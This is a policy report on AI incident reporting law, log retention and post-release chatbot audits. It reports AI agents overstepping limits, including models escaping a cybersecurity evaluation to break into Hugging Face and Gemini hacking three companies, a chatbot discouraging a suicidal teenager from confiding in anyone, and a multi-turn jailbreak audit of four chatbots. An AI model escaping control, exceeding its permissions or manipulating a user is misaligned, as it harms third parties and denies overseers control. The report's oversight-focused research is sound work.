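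The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so they do not consider it the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

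These definitions depend on whether the agent stayed within its limits, so an event can be a control incident without harming anybody. The visa applications seem to be an example. Under the broader usage, in which an incident is an event that contributed to harm, they were at most a near miss because the department processed none of them. An official count of control incidents would therefore mix harmless events with serious ones unless each report also recorded the damage. The agencies tell developers to score severity, but leave developing a scoring system to future work.

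### A chatbot that contributes to self-harm

Suppose a teenager in France talks to a general-purpose chatbot about suicide for several months and then dies. The family finds messages in which the chatbot discouraged the teenager from confiding in anyone. The case resembles allegations American families have made in court, and many people would expect a reporting law to cover this kind of harm first.

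Article 73 would not cover it even if it were fully in force, because a general-purpose chatbot is not in itself one of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Article 55 might cover it, because its definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", and the code of practice also counts serious harm to mental health. A developer that had signed the code would have ten days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

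The word "leads" is hard to apply because the Act doesn't settle how large the chatbot's part in a death must be. OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit by pointing to the help that ChatGPT had offered. A company that denies in court that its chatbot caused a death is unlikely to concede it in a report to the AI Office. A rule that required a report whenever a death and a troubling chat history coincided, with no admission of cause, would avoid much of this problem.

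The death would almost certainly not be reportable in California or New York. One death is below the threshold of more than fifty, and a chatbot that replied to its user's messages has not escaped its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The federal practices don't cover the death either, since they concern agents that overstep a task.

From July 2027, a separate California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count will include the times the safeguard worked as intended, but not the conversations in which the chatbot should have offered help and did not.

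### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Whether EU law obliged OpenAI to notify anyone is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, noting that the incident killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. This arguably leaves it outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity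 breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

The Act also may not apply because the failure happened during testing. Article 2 exempts the testing and development of models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a failure in the internal testing of an unreleased model. Regulators could answer that the test stopped being internal when the model reached another company's servers. The regulators' argument seems stronger to a layperson, but a less cooperative company could have used the uncertainty as a reason not to report the incident.

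*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. The officials' conclusion follows fairly directly from the statute. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and deception is reportable only if there is evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

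Neither case meets California's trigger for loss of control, which requires both a loss of control and a death or injury. Nobody had lost control of the chatbot when the teenager died, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its models. The federal definition of a control incident includes events during evaluation, so it would have covered the Hugging Face case, but the agencies published it three months later and it remains voluntary.

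### How wide should the duty be?

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, while these gaps were prominent in the news. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the American states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
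4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some of the legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would address the Hugging Face case most directly, and the seventh would connect reporting to correction. GovAI notes that the EU does not currently require developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident, so another company might repeat the failure.

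*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes both near misses and events that did harm in its working definition of an incident. If an agent escapes its test environment fifty times but causes damage only once, an authority that receives only reports of damage would learn of one escape. Reports of the other 49 would let it work out which safeguards fail repeatedly and which ones stop the agent before it does damage. They would also arrive earlier, possibly before anyone was hurt.

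The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting to exclude near misses, which companies would share voluntarily. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so their reports can't be compared. The objection is strong for consumer products. The hypothetical chatbot described earlier, with ten harmful conversations a day, would generate 3,650 reports a year if each one counted, and near misses would add many more. If an authority received 50,000 reports a year and had the staff to study only 1,000, chosen at random, it would see about one in fifty of the serious cases.

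A broad duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The duty begins when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that reads more of its logs has more events to report, more chances to miss a deadline and more written evidence of its own failures, while a competitor that reads none stays compliant. This is probably the strongest argument against a broad duty, and it applies most strongly to near misses, which a company can often avoid discovering because no victim comes forward.

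Authorities could meet part of the objection by sorting reports by severity. A developer might report a breakout within days and send a quarterly count of lesser events with a few examples. To counter companies' incentive not to look for failures, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, or penalise companies for failures that outsiders found first. The number of reports is also a much smaller worry for agents that escape their limits than for chatbots that give bad advice, because a modest office could read about every escape even if there were several hundred a year.

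Companies' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether voluntary disclosure is enough. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of breakouts, often weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Anthropic, however, reported the visa applications without being prompted.

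The EU and California already had mandatory reporting rules when these incidents happened, but GovAI notes that the public learned of the incidents from researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved. This record is not enough to conclude that mandatory reporting works better than voluntary reporting. It does show that a duty with a high threshold leaves most events to the company's discretion, much as if the duty did not exist. The Forum calls the first year of its voluntary exchange promising and credits it with concrete security improvements at member firms, but gives no figures.

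Both approaches rely on a developer to make the report. New York's law applies to companies that train very large models, but Matias and Zhang point to the growing number of agents built on smaller models that people download and run themselves. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. No AI company would have an incident log of the worm's spread. Matias and Zhang therefore call for incident reporting that is independent of developers. Victims and security firms could provide such reports, and California's emergency office must already accept reports from the public, though only of critical safety incidents.

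### Who investigates?

A company's own incident report reflects the questions the company chose to ask. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. GovAI says these voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The EU's rules would not have required an independent investigation.

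The argument for compulsory investigation is that the developer has the most to lose from some of the findings, such as whether managers had been warned beforehand. However, investigators would need access to model weights and security arrangements, which thieves also target, and few people outside the companies have the skills to study them. GovAI's restriction to sufficiently serious events reduces the burden, but someone still has to decide which events are serious, ideally before the cause is known.

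The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they produce hurried and unreliable reports. The European approach of a short first notice followed by fuller reports solves most of this problem. A company can usually tell within three days that its agent broke into somebody's server, even if it needs two months to explain why.

### Candour and liability

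A useful report describes what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. The company's lawyers will therefore advise it to report as little as the law allows.

A safe harbour is meant to change that advice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in voluntary schemes could pay a bond at the start and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. GovAI is more cautious and recommends only a pilot.

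The Super Intelligence Force has also urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to firms that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). This would mainly help businesses that suffer AI-driven attacks. A bank that reported weak defences, for example, would gain some protection, but little would change for the developer whose agent broke in.

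The objection is that this protection disadvantages the people who were harmed. The family of a teenager who died may have no other way of learning what the company knew about its chatbot. Without the threat of a sanction, the company is also less accountable in Bovens and Kun's sense. A company could even report early to shield facts that would otherwise have come out in court.

How serious this is depends on what the safe harbour protects. California and New York already keep reports out of public records, which shields a company's reputation but gives it no immunity from lawsuits. A stronger version would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying emails and logs. The strongest would waive penalties for the incident. The first two preserve most of what a victim needs, but it is hard to see why a developer that had contributed to a death should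 have its penalties waived.

American aviation rules make similar distinctions. Plaintiffs suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident, but they may use its investigators' factual reports. Pilots who report their own inadvertent violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event involved an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that promptly reported an escape in which nobody was hurt, and the family of a user who died could still sue.

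## What can be reconstructed from logs of a model's outputs?

Incident reports, investigations and lawsuits depend on a record of what an AI system did. Most of that record comes from logs, which software writes automatically each time the system handles a request. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve, and the federal agencies ask developers in their guidance to preserve evidence. Engineers can use logs to trace a known failure to its cause. They can also search logs for failures nobody has reported, which is much harder.

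### What a log has to contain

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant built on another company's model. A customer writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant tells her she can. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and two days later she is in hospital.

In this invented case, the assistant consulted a drug-interaction checker, but the checker timed out. The assistant then relied on an extract from the ibuprofen leaflet that ended just before the warning about blood thinners. Engineers need nine kinds of record to find this out.

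| Record | What nobody can determine without it |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the customer mentioned warfarin |
| Output | What the assistant told her, apart from what she remembers |
| Model version | Whether a recent update introduced the error |
| System prompt version | Whether the assistant had instructions to check for interactions that evening |
| Filter decisions | Whether the filter for medical advice passed the answer or never ran |
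| Tool calls | Whether the assistant consulted the interaction checker, and what came back |
| Retrieved text | Whether the leaflet extract lacked the warning or the model ignored it |
| Time | Whether the answer came before or after a change to the system |
| Account | Whom to warn, and whether she had mentioned warfarin in an earlier chat |

An engineer who had only the question and the answer would probably blame the model. The pharmacy might then add a sentence about warfarin to the system prompt, while the interaction checker kept timing out for customers who asked about other drugs.

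Language models generate text partly at random, so an engineer who repeats a customer's question may get a correct answer even if the customer got a wrong one. If the log is complete and the old model version is still available, engineers can recreate the original conditions and ask the question a thousand times to estimate how often the error occurs. They can run the same test after the fix. But a log can't show why the weights turned a particular input into a particular output, and it doesn't record whether the customer acted on the answer.

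The nine records may also belong to different companies. In this case, the model's developer might hold the input and output, a software supplier might hold the system prompt and the leaflet extract, and the pharmacy might hold the account. Their records may be impossible to match unless all three attach the same reference number to each request.

Even complete logs are of little use if nobody can interpret them. A group of American news publishers, including The New York Times, that is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement said in a court filing that OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Logs can also be wrong, and Xiyue (2026) warns in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* that faulty or compromised logging can make a model appear to have evaded monitoring. Xiyue proposes that developers spend the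 first six hours securing logs, recording model versions and documenting the full exchange, before anyone settles on an explanation.

### Finding failures that nobody has reported

The simplest way to search a large log is to read a random sample. Suppose failures occur at rate p, independently of one another. Each output is then free of failure with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n outputs is entirely free of failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one failure is therefore

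1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful output, a reviewer has to sample about 3/p outputs, where p is the fraction that are harmful. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, the sample is about 300,000, which would take 300 days to read at 1,000 a day. A reviewer who recognises only half of the harmful outputs would need to read twice as many, about 600,000.

Software can search far more conversations than people can read when it has something exact to look for. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that in the copyright case, OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, 1.2 per million, a random sample would need about 2.5 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of containing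 one. Software can compare millions of chats with a newspaper's archive, but it has no complete list of wrong answers about ibuprofen to compare them with.

Even in a sample of 20 million conversations, chance could produce 24 cases if the true rate were anywhere from about 15 to 36 per 20 million. The publishers raise a more serious objection, that the sample was not random. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web. If they are right, a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

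For harms with no exact text to match, companies can use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each conversation is to be harmful and flags the most likely ones for people to read. The chatbot in the earlier example has a million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would flag about 1,009 a day. One reviewer could read nearly all of them, and about one in 112 would be harmful, compared with one in 100,000 in a random sample.

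The tenth conversation is now even harder to find, because it's the only harmful one among the nearly one million that the classifier passed. At that rate, a random sample of passed conversations would need to contain about three million to have a 95 per cent chance of including a harmful one. A reviewer reading 1,000 a day would take more than eight years to get through them. A company can therefore measure how many of its flags are false alarms with fairly little review, but it can hardly measure how many harmful conversations its classifier misses.

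A developer can also have a model summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and show staff only the groups. Anthropic has described one such tool, Clio. To protect users' privacy, a tool like this leaves out names and drops small groups. It can reveal patterns that no classifier was built to detect, but only if they are common. If staff saw only groups with at least 1,000 users, a type of harmful conversation that occurred ten times a day, each time with a different user, would stay hidden for 100 days. The summaries also lack the details that engineers would need to replay a failure or warn the person affected.

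All these methods work badly when they examine outputs one at a time and the harm builds up over months. A chatbot that gradually persuades a teenager not to confide in anyone may never produce a message that a reviewer would flag. To see the pattern, someone has to read that teenager's conversations together, which is the most intrusive way to search a log.

### How long companies must keep logs

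The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, though they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* prescribes minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't specify whether a hiring system must log its system prompt or the documents it retrieved, so that depends on which events a provider or regulator considers relevant. A guide to complying with the Act, aai-institute's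 *Record keeping*, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and any changes that users make.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text published by activemind.legal. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. Other laws, particularly data protection law, take precedence over both duties, so the Act largely leaves those laws to settle conflicts between preserving evidence and protecting privacy.

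Lawmakers postponed these duties along with other rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

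Keeping logs for six months is enough to trace a fault like the pharmacy's, where the harm was obvious within days. It's less suitable for hiring, because a rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the software marked down everyone from their university. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, so how long the company keeps its logs depends on the company's terms, the user's choices and other laws. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes retention terms that vary by product, with exceptions where the law requires the company to keep data.

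| OpenAI service | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | As each user chooses; up to 30 days after deletion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators choose; up to 30 days after deletion |
| API, through which other companies build on the models | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
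| API with zero data retention | Never logged |

In late 2025, other companies kept consumer chats for widely different periods. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, or for up to three years if its reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if users let it train on them.

Zero retention appeals to hospitals, banks and law firms, which may not want another company to store their clients' confidential information. A filter can still check each conversation as it passes through. But if someone complains a week later, the developer has no record of the conversation to examine, and the only possible record is in the customer's own logs.

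A conversation that still exists may also be hard to search. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. In 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, after the company had retrieved and decompressed them. If a failure in ordinary use took two months to notice, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, its log would no longer be in a 30-day table.

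A company that publishes a model's weights has no logs of what the model does on other people's machines. A hosting firm or a hospital that runs the model can keep its own logs, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to do so if their use is high-risk. A person who runs the model on a laptop doesn't have to record anything. Open weights make reconstruction easier in one way, because old versions remain available. If a victim has kept the full exchange and knows which version and settings produced it, anyone with suitable hardware can try to reproduce the failure without the developer's permission.

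### The order to keep deleted chats

The copyright case made log retention a matter of public dispute. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

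By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep such chats without an order, and the publishers had presented figures suggesting that it was deleting many of them. Wang (2025) then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. It affected Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers, but not Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers.

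OpenAI had a reasonable case when it called this an overreach that broke its promises to users. In a letter quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, the company said that users share everything from financial information to intimate discussions of their wedding vows in chats they expect to be deleted. The users who had deleted chats were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article. Many chats also describe a spouse, patient or colleague who never agreed to OpenAI's terms. A large store of these chats may attract thieves, and people who know it exists may stop asking about the things they most need help with.

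The order lasted about four and a half months. The parties agreed that from 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to save new data, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve future logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains the publishers had listed.

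The dispute then moved to chats that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a start, with identifying details removed. OpenAI resisted handing over the whole sample, but *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, ruled on 5 January 2026 that it must. Stein reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. They had not, however, disclosed them to The New York Times. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

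In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting some after Wang's order. They also say it told the court it had no practical way to search its logs, when it already had tools to do so and a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence, according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). In November, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein would soon consider the main copyright questions.

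Outsiders cannot yet tell whose account of the search tools is right. This uncertainty is itself a problem for accountability, because a family or regulator that asks for records must rely on the company's description of what it can find.

### Can companies keep evidence without keeping everything?

A company could address the privacy objection by keeping logs for only a short time, such as 30 days. This limits what a thief or a court can obtain, and it is long enough to investigate failures that users notice at once, but not harm that builds up slowly or is reported later. To reduce this problem, the company could delete the text after 30 days but keep the model version, system prompt version, filter decisions and time for several years, since these reveal much less about a person. If a customer had saved a screenshot of the text, the company could still establish which system had produced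 it.

Companies can also restrict who sees the logs. OpenAI stored the chats covered by Wang's order separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. This protects users from curious employees, but OpenAI said it could use the chats only to meet legal obligations, so engineers could not search them for harmful answers. A company also cannot promise that a court will never demand access.

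Removing personal details makes wider access safer, but it can also remove evidence. When OpenAI first delivered the 20 million chats in December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and the company supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In the pharmacy case, software that blacked out health information would remove the word "warfarin", and the assistant's answer would look harmless. With lighter redaction, a person's job, town and illness may identify them even without a name.

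The third possibility is to keep only flagged conversations. In late 2025, Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep these for up to two years, much longer than most deleted chats. This is an efficient way to study known harms, but the log would lack the failures that the classifier missed, including the kinds that nobody had thought to look for. The burden would also fall on particular people, since a self-harm classifier flags users at their most vulnerable and the company would keep their conversations the longest.

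A combination seems better than any of these alone. A company could keep full text for a short time and technical details for years. It could also keep flagged cases and a small random sample of the rest under restricted access. Only the random sample could reveal an unfamiliar but fairly common failure. It won't reveal a one-in-a-million failure, and some evidence will be lost.

The least intrusive improvement would be to stop deletion of a conversation when its user complains about it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. Their advice is meant for lawsuits, but the same feature would help the pharmacy's customer, who has good reason to want her conversation kept.

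## What can outside auditors establish after release?

Logs can show how a chatbot failed, but the company that owns them decides who may search them. Outsiders can test the system themselves without those logs. An audit after release is a structured test or investigation of a deployed system by people who did not build it. Its value depends mainly on whether the auditors have access to the public product, the interface for software developers, or the company's internal records and staff.

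### Three kinds of access

| Kind of audit | What the auditors see | What they can establish | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The answers an ordinary account receives | What a user could obtain on a given date, with every filter and system prompt in place | Which part of the system caused a result |
| Developer interface (API) | Answers from a named version, usually with fewer protections around it | How two versions or two companies' models compare under the same test | How the consumer app behaves |
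| Inside the company | Staff, internal tests, records and unreleased models, as far as the company agrees | What the company knew, and whether its monitoring works | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Auditors can best find out what protection users have by testing the public product, because it includes everything the company has added to the model. The product is poorly suited to controlled experiments, though, because the company may switch an account to a different model without notice. Those experiments are easier to repeat through the API, where developers can usually request a particular version.

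Neither kind of test shows how often real users encounter a failure, or what managers did when they heard about one. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations months earlier, and some of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to tell the police. Managers decided against it, and outside testing would not have uncovered that decision.

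### Four chatbots under the same attack

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Montreal used the first two kinds of access in May and June 2026. Its *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against harms listed in Bill C-34, Canada's proposed online safety law. The audit covered six of the bill's seven categories: non-consensual intimate images, cyberbullying of children, inducing children to harm themselves, fomenting hatred, inciting violence, and terrorism. It left out child sexual abuse material for legal and ethical reasons.

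The team defined ten harmful objectives and pursued each in English and French, up to three times per system. A separate AI model played the user, opening with a harmless question and moving towards the objective over as many as 20 turns. The test therefore represents a determined user rather than somebody who asks once. Another model, from a company outside the audit, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was, with 0 for any refusal. A score of 0.75 counted as a successful attack. Human editors reviewed the scored conversations and found that errors were rare.

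Of 420 valid conversations, 145 ended in a successful attack, or 35 per cent. Each figure below comes from 60 conversations.

| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks on the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% (GPT-5.3-chat) | 38% (mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5) |
| Gemini | 62% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 67% (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite) |
| Claude | 2% (Haiku 4.5) | 7% (Haiku 4.5) |
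| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

In a policy memo about the audit, Steel and colleagues describe a fortyfold gap between products, which compares 40 successes against Gemini's consumer app with one against Claude's API. Among the consumer apps alone, the largest gap is about thirteenfold, between Gemini and Meta AI. Between the APIs it is 37 to 1, but one more success against Claude would have halved that ratio. The products clearly differ a great deal, but the audit can't establish precisely how much.

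The differences between each product's app and API are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT's app resisted more attacks than its API, but the two ran different models, so the audit can't separate the effect of the app's extra protections from that of the model. Gemini's app was no safer than its API. Claude resisted most attacks in both its app and its API, which suggests that its protection came mainly from the model's training.

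With Meta AI, by contrast, a filter stopped 87 per cent of conversations, usually at the harmless opening question, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a chatbot that answered nothing would have scored perfectly. Meta AI's 5 per cent therefore does not show that it is as good as Claude at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

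The audit also suggests that counting referrals to crisis services, a popular measure of safety, can miss harmful responses. Chatbots offered a crisis line or similar help in 49 of the 84 conversations about self-harm, but in three of those 49 they also supplied the harmful content. The annual figures that California will collect on companion chatbots count such referrals, so they would not distinguish those three conversations from the other 46.

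Paying customers may have had different protection, because the team used free accounts and, for Claude, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The team also reached the APIs through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which may not behave exactly like the companies' own services. The harms varied in severity. The cyberbullying tests produced generic insults, while some of the self-harm answers contained information a user could act on directly.

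### An update that moved harms in opposite directions

Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit. The team ran the full set of API tests on both versions, with the same objectives, attacking model and judge. Overall, attacks succeeded in 35 of 60 conversations with the old version (58 per cent) and 37 of 60 with the new one (62 per cent). A company or regulator looking only at this total would conclude that the update had changed nothing.

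| Harm | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism (English only) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The new version also offered crisis help in 9 of 12 self-harm conversations, up from 2. The success rate rose from 57 to 77 per cent in English but fell from 60 to 47 per cent in French, so auditors who tested only one language would have reached the wrong conclusion about the update as a whole.

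These are small numbers. If the update had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one for cyberbullying about once in 66 comparisons, and one as large as that for self-harm about once in 28. Those odds hold only if every conversation is independent, and comparing six categories gives six chances to find a striking result. The exact size of any one change is therefore not very reliable. Still, one would expect large changes in both directions if Google had improved some behaviours at the expense of others, which is a familiar problem in retraining.

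After the update, Google could have truthfully announced that successful self-harm attacks had fallen by more than half, even though every cyberbullying attack now worked. The update may still have been an improvement on balance, because the self-harm answers were more dangerous, but an average that gives each conversation equal weight can't show whether it was. Testing only the harm that a company says it has fixed would miss other harms that got worse.

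### How to check a claimed fix

To check a company's claim that its chatbot no longer gives a certain kind of dangerous advice, an auditor needs a record of the original test that includes the exact wording of every turn, the date, the model version, the type of account and the rule for scoring answers. Keeping the full answers also helps, because one judge can then score the old and new results together.

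The auditor should first repeat the original test several times. In the Canadian audit, repeated attempts at the same objective on the same system produced both successes and failures in 27 per cent of cases. A single refusal after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

Next the auditor should try new wordings that the company has not seen. If engineers have only taught a filter to recognise the published questions, it will block those questions but still let close variants through. Ideally the auditor also runs the new wordings on the old version, because they may be easier or harder than the originals.

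Here is an invented example, with 100 conversations in each group.

| Wordings | Harmful answers, old version | Harmful answers, new version | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 6 | 24 points | 14 to 34 points |
| New | 28 | 22 | 6 points | −6 to 18 points |

The interval is the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of conversations, it is approximately

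(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The interval for the original wordings lies entirely above zero, so the company did change something. The interval for the new wordings includes zero, so the results are consistent with a useful improvement, no improvement or a slight deterioration. The company's claim holds for the questions it knew about, but nobody has yet shown that it holds more widely.

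The auditor would need about 800 conversations with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 28 to 22 per cent. The 1,600 conversations would be affordable at roughly $450, given that the Canadian team spent about $17 on ChatGPT's API to obtain 60 valid ones. The team's whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, which excludes the researchers' time and the use of the university's own computers to run the attacking model.

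Checking a fix for a rare failure is as hard as finding the failure in logs. After 100 tests with no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If a flaw appears once in 100,000 conversations and the auditor doesn't know what provokes it, the best evidence of a fix is a fall in harmful conversations in the company's own logs.

The auditor should also test related harms, as the Gemini update shows, and some harmless requests. Harmless requests matter because a chatbot could stop giving dangerous advice about depression by refusing to discuss it at all, which few people would call a successful fix. Filters can change without a new version name, so the results apply to a particular date as well as a particular version.

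### Working inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began in October with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable models. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

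| Organisation at OpenAI | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
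| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI sets the limits of Transluce's access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may see a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

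Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

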